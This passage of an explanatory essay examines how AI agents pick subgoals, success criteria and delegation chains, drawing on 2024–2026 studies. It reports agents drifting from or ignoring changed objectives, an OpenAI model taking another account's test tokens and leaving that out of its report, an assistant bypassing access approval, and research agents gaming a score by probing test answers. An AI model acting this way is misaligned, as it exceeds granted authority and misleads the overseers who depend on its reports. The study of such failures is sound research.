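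Results varied widely among the four models, all from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for failing to sell them in the hardest version. In that version, after a 64-quarter profit phase, the agent received messages urging it to keep pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, without such messages. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

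Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they cleared the agent's context after the profit phase but kept its instructions and investments, longer profit phases no longer led to more drift. They also tried replacing the agent's earlier responses with random text. Agents that had seen more of this text tended to do worse, though most of these correlations weren't statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drift came mainly from agents copying the pattern of their own past actions.

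This makes the result look less like a change in the agent's goals. An agent that buys profitable stocks because its record is full of such purchases is more like the woman driving to her old office. It doesn't care about profit the way the solar engineer cares about solar power. The fund's money still ends up in the wrong companies, so the operator has reason to worry either way.

Newer models do better, with an important exception. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested several models from 2025 in the same simulation, this time with profit as the lasting objective and low emissions as the temporary one. Their main score was

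*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*B*<sub>aligned</sub> − *B*<sub>misaligned</sub>) / *B*<sub>total</sub>,

where the *B* terms are the amounts invested in stocks that fit the objective, in stocks that don't, and overall. A score of 0 means that everything is in the right stocks, and a score of 1 means that everything is in the wrong ones. The newer models nearly always recognized when the temporary phase had ended, and most then drifted little, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble.

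The exception came when the newer models took over partway through from GPT-4o mini, with its record of drifting as their context. After a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0 within the 10 quarters allowed. The others typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Most models recovered better in a second simulation, where they had to decide the order of a hospital queue. Both simulations forced a choice between two opposed objectives, which is simpler than most real jobs.

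Some of the apparent drift came from how the agent interpreted its instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its objective under the vaguer wording, but followed it perfectly when the instructions explicitly required it to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held.

Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator changes the objective. After 15 quarters, they rewrote the agent's instructions to make low emissions the objective instead of profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly switched. The researchers don't know whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the change or disregarded it, but in either case the operator's use of her formal authority over the objective had no effect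 on them.

Coding agents can also depart from their instructions in favor of something they learned to value in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 consecutive programming tasks and a standing rule. One such rule required them to skip a repeated security check to save time. Comments in the code argued against the rule, and some looked like warnings from colleagues. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in all ten runs. When the rule instead required the check and the comments argued for speed, it mostly followed the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the speed rule, but Haiku often broke a different rule, which favored useful data over privacy, once comments urged it to.

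This resembles hyper-critical help, since an agent may drop a request to protect the client from a security risk. But a notice in the comments that seems to come from the company's lawyers is some evidence of what the company wants, so an agent that follows it might be reinterpreting its instructions rather than pursuing its own aim. Still, comments in favor of speed had much less effect, which suggests that trained values had some influence. The codebases were small, and Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the rules were somewhat contrived.

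### Serving the objective without permission

A subgoal can pass the dependence test and still be one the agent had no right to pursue. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while devising workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task.

Suppose the checkout page is slow because it waits for a database that belongs to another team. The agent finds a password in an old configuration file, logs in and reorganizes the database so that searches run faster. It would not have touched the database if the page had been fast, so the subgoal is derived. But the operator asked the agent to improve her code, and it has altered another team's system.

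OpenAI reported a case of this kind in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an internal research model needed tokens for a cryptocurrency test network to complete a task. When it couldn't get any in the normal way, it searched for accounts whose recovery phrases were publicly known, found one with enough tokens and spent them. The tokens had no monetary value. The model briefly considered whether this was ethical, decided that the tokens were effectively abandoned, and left their origin out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that the model needed the owner's consent but had relied on its own estimate of the harm.

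Judging from this description, the model sought the tokens only for its task and would have ignored the account if it had already had some, so it passes the dependence test. But it decided for itself that an owner's permission isn't needed when the harm seems negligible. That is a standard for how to pursue an objective, and an agent can get it badly wrong without having an objective of its own. The operator couldn't have fixed this by approving the plan, because the tokens weren't hers to give.

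Requests usually name a result without stating what the agent is permitted to do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. Approving each step separately doesn't fully solve this. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorize tasks while agents decide on single operations, so a person could approve 47 plausible operations without approving their combined effect.

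An agent's permission can also end without anyone revoking it. Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* discusses section 3.09 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer consent. The rule doesn't apply directly to AI systems, but it fits the codebase case well. If the agent discovers overnight that the company has sold the shop and its software, it should stop and ask, even though its instructions haven't changed.

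An agent can be allowed or forbidden to pursue a subgoal, whether or not the subgoal depends on the objective.

| | The agent has permission | The agent doesn't have permission |
|---|---|---|
| It would drop the subgoal once it stopped serving the objective | Profiling the slow function | Reorganizing another team's database to speed up the page |
| It would keep the subgoal anyway | Renaming variables to suit its taste, after the operator said it could | Replacing the login system after the operator said to leave it alone |

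### Who decides in practice

Most agents work with someone who can step in, so the agent may not make all of these choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. *Planning decisions* covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. *Execution decisions* included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

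On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around 10 actions per prompt, sometimes more than 100. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt in typical novice sessions and about 12 in typical expert sessions. People can delegate openly out of ignorance, as when an operator has no idea why her page is slow, but these figures suggest that expertise also lets people hand over longer stretches of work. Experts may simply give instructions precise enough for the agent to follow for longer.

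These figures support the view that people mostly decide what to do and agents mostly decide how. But they don't separate the choice of subgoals from the choice of objective, because planning decisions include both "which approach to take" and "what counts as done". The percentages also give every decision the same weight, so choosing to replace a login system counts no more than choosing which file to edit. And if Claude suggests a plan and the user types "yes", one could reasonably credit the decision to either of them.

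The study also covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic notes that non-interactive use accounts for a substantial share of activity. Agents that work unattended may make more of the planning decisions, although some operators may write detailed plans for them in advance. All the classifications depend on a model's reading of the transcripts, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

*When AI builds itself* describes a separate test of how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found a moment in each when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's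 proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Across 129 such moments, it judged Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers do in general. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices as a baseline for comparing models. Even for that purpose, 129 moments is a small sample, and each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Nobody carried out the proposed steps to see whether they would have worked, and a Claude judge may favor the way Claude models approach a problem. The improvement is still worth taking seriously, but the models improved at choosing subgoals for a problem that a person had already set.

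### Fixing the subgoals in advance

An operator could try to avoid these problems by deciding beforehand which subgoals the agent may pursue. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, took this approach in its late-2025 versions. These versions say that an agent on a long task should stay within a *scope of autonomy* shared with the user. The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, whether it may acquire resources or pass work to other agents, and when it has to stop and ask. It also includes a point at which the agent must stop unless the user renews the scope. A separate rule bars the model from adopting additional goals, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves.

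This rules out many additions and some unauthorized means, but it leaves a good deal to the agent. A user can set the scope explicitly, or the agent can infer it from context, such as its role in an organization or the norms of an industry. Inferring the scope requires the same kind of interpretation as the original instruction. Even with a written scope, the agent has to decide whether a new step serves a permitted subgoal or is itself a new subgoal. An agent told to "speed up the checkout page" could take that to include changing the database behind it. The operator could prevent this by listing every permitted step, but that would be closed delegation, and she would be doing most of the planning herself.

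In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose sorting actions by how much oversight they need. The agent may take some actions without review, may propose others but must wait for a person's approval, and may never take the rest, whatever its instructions. For the codebase, the operator might let the agent profile functions freely, require approval before it replaces the login system, and forbid it to touch other teams' databases. Arora and colleagues also want explicit stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, because they think the people specifying the system should decide whether the agent keeps trying. Such a condition might have helped in the test-network case, where the agent kept looking for tokens after the normal route had failed. Arora and colleagues developed the proposal with advice from two experienced practitioners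 and illustrate it with worked examples, but haven't yet tested it on real systems.

Soto would have an external system decide whether a new action is permitted whenever the task changes materially, so that the decision doesn't depend on the agent's drive to finish. Such a system could reliably block the agent from logging in to another team's database. It would have much more trouble with the 90% coverage target, because the agent already has permission to write tests and can treat coverage as the meaning of "improved" without taking any action that anyone thought to restrict.

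## Deciding what counts as success

An agent that has chosen its subgoals still needs a success criterion to tell a good result from a poor one. Suppose the agent told to "improve this codebase" has written two patches, or sets of changes to the code. Both pass every test, but the operator will use only one. Patch A makes the code 30% faster and 10% longer, while Patch B makes it 5% faster and 20% shorter.

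One way to compare them is to give speed a weight *w* and brevity the rest of the weight:

score = *w* × (% gain in speed) + (1 − *w*) × (% reduction in length).

If *w* is 0.7, patch A scores 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (−10) = 18 and patch B scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5. Other weights give other results:

| Weight on speed | Weight on brevity | Patch A | Patch B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 18 | 9.5 | A |
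| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 | 15.5 | B |

The winner changes when *w* is 6/11, or about 0.55. Whoever sets the weights picks the winner without changing any code. Equal weights favor B, even though they may look neutral.

Researchers often train language models with scores of this kind. They use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an answer, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula as

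*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *s*(*c*<sub>*k*</sub>, *x*, *y*),

where *s* is the score that answer *y* to task *x* gets on criterion *c*<sub>*k*</sub>, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is that criterion's weight.

### Criterion and method

An operator could set *w* at 0.7 and let the agent write any patch. If the agent writes one that makes the code 40% faster and 5% longer, that patch scores 26.5 and wins, so the agent's freedom gets the operator more of what she asked for. Another operator could dictate every edit in patches A and B, then let the agent choose between them by its own weights. This agent has no freedom of method, but it decides whether the operator gets faster code or shorter code.

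A theory from cognitive science supports giving the criterion this much importance. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) represent a goal as a program that takes a record of someone's behavior and returns a score. If that is what a goal is, then whoever writes the scoring program sets the goal. They asked people to invent games in a virtual bedroom and translated 98 of the games into such programs. They also built a model that invents games, and human raters couldn't distinguish its games from people's when the games were of similar kinds. But the model searched for games that scored well on a measure of human likeness learned from the human examples, so even a system for inventing goals relied on a criterion that came from outside it.

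Control of the method can still affect the outcome. If the agent never writes patch B, the operator can't choose it, whatever weights she sets. But with a weight of 0.3 on speed, she can at least see that patch A scores only 2 and ask for something better. The method also matters for reasons unrelated to the objective, as when OpenAI's research model spent someone else's tokens. The claim is only that the criterion is better evidence than the method of whose objective the agent is pursuing. Anthropic's figures on planning decisions can't settle this claim because they don't separate choices of criterion from choices of method.

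### Five kinds of evaluator

We can order evaluators by how much of the criterion people leave to a model:

1. A program that people wrote scores the result.
2. A person judges the result.
3. A model applies a rubric that people wrote.
4. A model writes the rubric too.
5. The agent decides for itself that it is done.

**A fixed program.** AlphaEvolve's evaluation function *h* is a simple example. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is harder to classify, because GPT-4 wrote scoring functions of its own, called reward functions, to train simulated robots. A reward function scores a robot's behavior throughout training, giving it frequent feedback so that it can learn something difficult, such as passing an object from one hand to the other. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 candidate functions. The system trained a robot with each one, measured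 how well the robots did the task, and gave GPT-4 the best function and its training statistics to improve on. After five rounds, GPT-4's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

Eureka searches for the reward function *R* that maximizes

*F*(*A*<sub>*M*</sub>(*R*)),

where *A*<sub>*M*</sub>(*R*) is the behavior that the robot learns from *R*, and *F* is a fitness function that measures success at the task. *F* came with the benchmark. For 20 of the tasks, it simply recorded whether the robot had succeeded. GPT-4 could write any *R* it liked, but the system kept *R* only if it led to a high *F*. The reward function looks like a success criterion, but in this system it is part of the method. To find out who controls the criterion, we have to look for the evaluator that no other evaluator checks.

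People can judge whether an agent's work succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, went through blind review at a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to make a scoring program check for, but they also disagree with each other. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

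In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model Llama 2 70B grade its own answers. It wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5 using a rubric written by humans. Training then made answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. After two rounds of training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became better at grading, but hardly improved in mathematics and logical reasoning.

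The "self-rewarding" model graded its own answers by a standard that the researchers chose. They wrote the rubric, which gave points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They also trained the model on sample gradings, keeping only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extends the idea by having the model judge each step of its reasoning, which addresses the weakness in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another extension, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. Meta-Rewarding adds this step because a judge that stops improving encourages *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

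*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version with no rubric at all. The reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log *π*(*y* | *x*),

where *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model itself gives to that answer. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the first gets the higher reward even if it is wrong. The criterion is then just the model's own confidence.

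A model trained on a rubric written by people won't necessarily improve in the ways people care about most. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, while a separate model did the grading. The number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

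A model can write the rubric used to grade an agent's answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with sources. For most training questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from search results. During training, GPT-4.1 compared several of the agent's answers and added criteria for their strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word. A smaller model graded the answers. With this training, the agent's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. People had written or checked the rubrics for those benchmarks, so the final test didn't depend on GPT-4.1's criteria.

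Shao and colleagues' system dropped any new criterion that gave every answer the same score and kept those with the widest spread of scores. This makes sense for training, because a criterion that every answer meets can't help the agent improve. But if every answer left out a drug's most dangerous side effect, a new criterion about that side effect would give them all the same score, and the system would drop it.

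In *DR Tulu*, the models that wrote and applied the rubric were separate from the agent in training. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, combined all of these roles in one model, called SERA. It splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to a copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the parent writes a rubric for the subtask. Another run of the same model then gives the copy's work a score of

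*s* = *g* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub> *c*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *g* is 1 if the copy completed the subtask and 0 if it didn't, *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is its score from 0 to 1 on criterion *j*, and the weights *w*<sub>*j*</sub> add up to 1. The parent can't change the rubric afterward to suit the work.

Untrained, the model wrote poor rubrics that helped little. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained it to write better ones, but they didn't use success at the overall task as the reward. The same model writes the rubrics and does the work, so its scores might have risen without any improvement in the work. They used attempts at subtasks that a program or an outside judge had checked, and penalized any rubric that failed to rank successes above failures. For a success that scores *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and a failure that scores *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, the penalty is

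max(0, *δ* − *s*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where *δ* is the margin by which the success should win. If *δ* is 0.2, a rubric that gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.7 has a penalty of 0.3. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.5 has no penalty. SERA beat earlier agents of this type by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another. Lyu and colleagues also tried rewarding rubrics for spreading scores out, without checking them against real outcomes, and this made SERA worse.

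*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model graded on its own rubric could write a few trivial, easily met criteria, so the paper's training method also grades each answer on a separate reference rubric. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training loop in which the model also writes the criteria for its next round.

An ordinary coding agent stops when it decides it has finished. Kirgis and colleagues mention PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has a fixed amount of time to train a small model. Someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. A program still scored the result, so the agent decided only when to stop. An agent told to "improve this codebase" may also decide what would justify stopping.

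### A fixed score and an open question

Two studies from 2026 gave agents a lot of freedom over how to do AI research, but had very different success criteria. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the experiment described earlier, in which Claude agents worked on *weak-to-strong* supervision. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The full account is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

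PGR = (*P* − *P*<sub>weak</sub>) / (*P*<sub>strong</sub> − *P*<sub>weak</sub>),

where *P* is the strong model's performance under the agents' method, *P*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak model's own performance, and *P*<sub>strong</sub> is the best the strong model could do. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the best possible result is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

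In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported giving agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it has seen before. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

| | Wen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
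|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents | One main Claude Opus 4.8 agent per question, with helpers |
| Success criterion | PGR | Good enough for a top machine-learning conference |
| Evaluator | A program, as often as the agents liked | The original authors, at the end |
| Resources | 800 cumulative hours, about $18,000 | Six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing time |
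| Result | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers who spent seven days | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections |

The human-written rubric in the Anthropic experiment was a scoring program. Leaving most of the method to the agents seems to have helped, since they did worse in informal tests during development when the researchers prescribed a workflow. Starting each agent in a different, loosely described direction did help.

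However, the agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Agents also worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked to the same test that produced the final score, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated.

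The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. This was a weak test because Anthropic tried only one method there and used a simple way of scoring.

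Anthropic used a better safeguard in an August follow-up, in which Claude looked for ways to fix 10 alignment failures, such as deception. Anthropic then tested the best methods on benchmarks it had withheld. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, while human researchers closed 20%.

The agents in the Kirgis study could also get plenty of feedback on their drafts from their own AI reviewer and several outside reviewing tools. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly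 after another rejection, and both agents had spent less than half of their budget for model use.

After its early attempts failed, the agent working on the detector argued that no such detector was possible and wrote a paper about that instead. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent was supposed to build a detector, but it switched to the easier objective of reporting that it couldn't. The study's design may be partly to blame, because it required a paper and didn't let the agents give up. A repeat of this project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ran into most of the same problems.

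This comparison suggests that agents can invent good methods when a fixed score shows them whether they're making progress, but have trouble judging progress themselves. It doesn't prove that the score made the difference. The Anthropic agents had more money and more hours, and Anthropic chose their problem because it had a single objective measure of success. Original research may also be harder than weak-to-strong training, no matter who judges it. A better test would give two groups of agents the same problem and show only one group the score.

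The Kirgis study covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Still, the agents did all the engineering without help, which makes their poor research decisions more noticeable.

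Other results from Anthropic fit this pattern. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up some training code, which must still pass fixed checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks also reached 76% in May 2026. That is weaker evidence against the pattern than it seems, because a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded and at least some of the tasks had a clear finish. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The engineer had left the method open, but anyone could check whether the jobs were still crashing.

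### When people have the final say

An agent's success criterion is arguably only provisional, because a person decides whether to accept the work. The Kirgis study supports this view. Its agents submitted their papers as complete, but the researchers rejected them.

This is a good reply as long as the person can check the work, does check it, and has a standard that doesn't come from the agent, but these conditions often aren't met.

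**The person can't check the work.** Suppose an agent delivers a 60,000-line redesign that its operator doesn't understand. She accepts it because all the tests pass, but the agent wrote the tests. She made the final decision using a criterion the agent supplied. The redesign could still be wrong by her own standard, and she may never find out. Wen and colleagues say they still understand their agents' methods, and that checking a method takes far less time than inventing one. They expect this to change if researchers reward only results.

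The operator could test the redesign in ways the agent doesn't know about, as Anthropic did with its withheld benchmarks. This works for speed and reliability, but is less useful for qualities such as how easy the new design will be to extend. She could also ask another AI to judge it, but then she would be relying on that model's criterion.

**The operator checks only a sample.** Suppose the agent has made thousands of small changes and the operator checks 20 at random. If she would reject a share *q* of all the changes, the chance that her sample includes none of the bad ones is about (1 − *q*)<sup>20</sup>.

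| Share she would reject | Chance that 20 random checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 1% |

Sampling is therefore better at revealing a standard that the agent applies everywhere than at finding rare mistakes. If the agent has made most of the code longer to gain a little speed, she will soon notice. But this depends on her choosing the sample. If the agent writes 50 patches, scores them with a weight of 0.7 on speed and shows her the best three, she may never see anything like patch B. She can reject all three, but she won't know what the other 47 were like. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI-written papers. A developer can submit many of them and report only the ones that reviewers accept.

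People often find it easier to react to something than to say in advance what they want. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to develop criteria for judging agents. People read a record of what an agent did and comment on it, for example that it shouldn't keep clicking a disabled button. A model groups similar comments into criteria, and another model applies them. The resulting criteria covered up to 88% of what people had commented on. The method could add criteria as the agents improved and began to behave in new ways.

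These criteria come from human judgments, but people could comment only on the behavior they saw. The operator with two patches can likewise judge only what the agent shows her. If it shows her only patch A, with a chart of falling page-load times, she may come to want speed, just as the chart of slow pages could lead her to ask for it. Her acceptance then isn't an independent check on the agent's choice, because that choice helped produce the standard she applied.

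She could protect herself by setting the weights before she sees any patches, just as SERA's parent agent has to write its rubric before the work begins. But the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often learned what they wanted by looking at results, and she may likewise find that her weights were wrong once she sees the patches. She could also have the agent show her the best patch under each of several weightings. She would then see both A and B, and what she would give up by choosing each, before deciding how much speed matters.

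## When the operator is itself an AI

An AI agent often gets its instructions from another AI agent. Suppose an operator tells agent A to "improve this codebase", which runs an online shop. A decides that the codebase most needs a faster checkout page, tells agent B to make the page load in under a second, and later judges whether B has succeeded. B's objective is external in all four senses. A came up with it and can cancel it, A's judgment overrides B's, and B does the work because A asked.

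The operator may see it differently. If she bought A and B as a single product, she gave that product a three-word instruction, and it set its own target, worked toward it and declared the work a success. Both descriptions fit the same events, but they differ over whether "the agent" is B or the pair.

### Where the agent ends

We can state the problem more exactly. Let *S* be the group of parties that we treat as one agent, and let source(*O*) be the party that came up with the objective *O*. Then *O* is external to *S* in origin when

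source(*O*) ∉ *S*.

The same definition works for authority, standard and purpose if we replace the source with whoever fills that role. A is the source of the one-second target, so the target is external to {B} and self-chosen by {A, B}. Making *S* larger can turn an external objective into a self-chosen one, but never the reverse. Even AlphaEvolve's objective becomes self-chosen if *S* includes the user who wrote the evaluation function *h*. We therefore need a reason for where we draw the boundary of *S*.

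One reasonable test of whether A and B are separate is whether B could misunderstand A, refuse the task, or keep working for someone else after A has stopped.

Two AI systems are easy to recognize as separate agents if different companies run them. Suppose a shop's AI system, A, hires B from a software-testing firm that uses another developer's model. B has its own owner, its own safety rules and probably other customers. Signing a contract doesn't make the shop and the testing firm one agent, and it doesn't merge their AI systems into one either, so B's target is external.

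Copies of one model are harder to separate. If B runs on the same model as A but has its own context, it knows only what A has told it, and it can misread A's message. But the copies share trained preferences. If the operator has no view about speed versus defects and A leans toward speed, B probably does too, and will rarely object. In a system like SERA, where a parent agent writes the rubric for a copy of itself, the two agents therefore have separate information but largely the same values.

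A model can also prompt itself. An agent that writes "next, speed up the checkout page" in its own context and then does so is following its own plan rather than an operator's instruction. It can drop that plan, just as a person can cross out any item on her own to-do list.

The case is less clear when an agent's written instruction outlasts the reasoning behind it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that each had a checklist file. By default, a background program told each agent to follow its checklist every 30 minutes. The agents could edit this file and their own operating instructions, so an agent could write a task that a later run would receive as an instruction, possibly without the original reasoning in its context. This is nearly the same as one copy of an agent instructing another, except that the run that wrote the task has ended and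 can't judge the result. In practice, the agents very rarely used the checklist this way and usually asked people for detailed instructions, though bugs in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

Finally, two agents can assign each other work. Agent A asks agent B to write tests for the checkout page. B finds the code hard to test and asks A to simplify it, and A then asks B to document the new structure. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this mutual delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. Each task comes from outside the agent that carries it out, but after 20 exchanges every recent task has come from within the pair. Luck and d'Inverno's point that a chain of adopted goals has to start somewhere still holds. If the operator's instruction started the exchange and she can still call it off, the two agents are working on her objective,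 though they may be doing it badly.

Where to draw the boundary depends on what we want to know. To find out why B built the wrong thing, we should draw it around B and look at what A wrote. An operator who wants to know whether the work still follows her instruction should draw it around everything between herself and the result. For her, the one-second target is just a subgoal that one program passed to another.

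### How agents delegate to each other

Tomašev and colleagues call the party that assigns a task the *delegator* and the party that takes it on the *delegatee*. Either can be a human or an AI. In their view, delegation splits up a job and also assigns responsibility and authority, which makes someone accountable for the outcome.

Requests differ in *granularity*. "Halve the number of database queries on the checkout page" is fine-grained, while "speed up the shop" is coarse, so the agent that receives it has to divide the job further and may pass parts of it on. If it does, the result is a *delegation chain*, in which each agent passes part of its task to the next. For example, if B gives agent C the job of removing whatever slows the page down, the chain runs from the operator through A and B to C.

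Tomašev and colleagues propose that permissions shrink at each step in such a chain, so that B gives C access only to what C needs. Because A has no agreement with C and often can't watch it, B checks C's work and signs a report on it, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C properly. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C. For long chains, they suggest *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

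A chain can follow all of these rules and still do the wrong thing. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organizations, where it means the range of instructions a person carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, safety filters and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly violate them. Suppose the operator wants fewer customers to abandon their purchases. A interprets this as a request for speed, B tells C to remove slow items, and C deletes the product reviews that had persuaded people to buy. Each instruction is harmless in itself, so no agent has grounds to refuse.

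Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are acceptable but ambiguous, by challenging the delegator or asking a human. They also warn that people who receive too many such questions start approving everything out of habit.

Another of their proposals, *contract-first decomposition*, fits open-ended instructions less well. It requires a delegator to keep dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. This is sensible for a job like making a page load in under a second. But when the instruction is "improve this codebase", each division replaces some of the vague aim with something measurable. Unless someone asks the operator, the agents that divide the task also decide what she means by "improve". The paper doesn't test the framework on working chains.

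### What ten handoffs do to an instruction

Small errors add up in a long chain of agents. Suppose each handoff preserves the operator's intent with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and no later agent recovers what an earlier one lost. The intent then survives *n* handoffs with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.60 for ten handoffs.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a 3% loss per handoff, which gives a total loss of 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The book describes these figures as the share of the intent lost. That is right if the intent consists of many requirements that are each equally likely to be lost. If the intent is a single requirement, the figures are the probability that it has been lost.

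Checks help a great deal in this model. If a checker repairs 80% of the losses after each handoff, the probability of getting through one handoff rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

| Handoffs | Chance that the intent survives without checks | Chance with a check after each handoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

A single check against the operator's own words after the tenth handoff would do about as well if it also repaired 80% of losses, since 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.92. But by then the agents may have done a lot of work on the wrong task.

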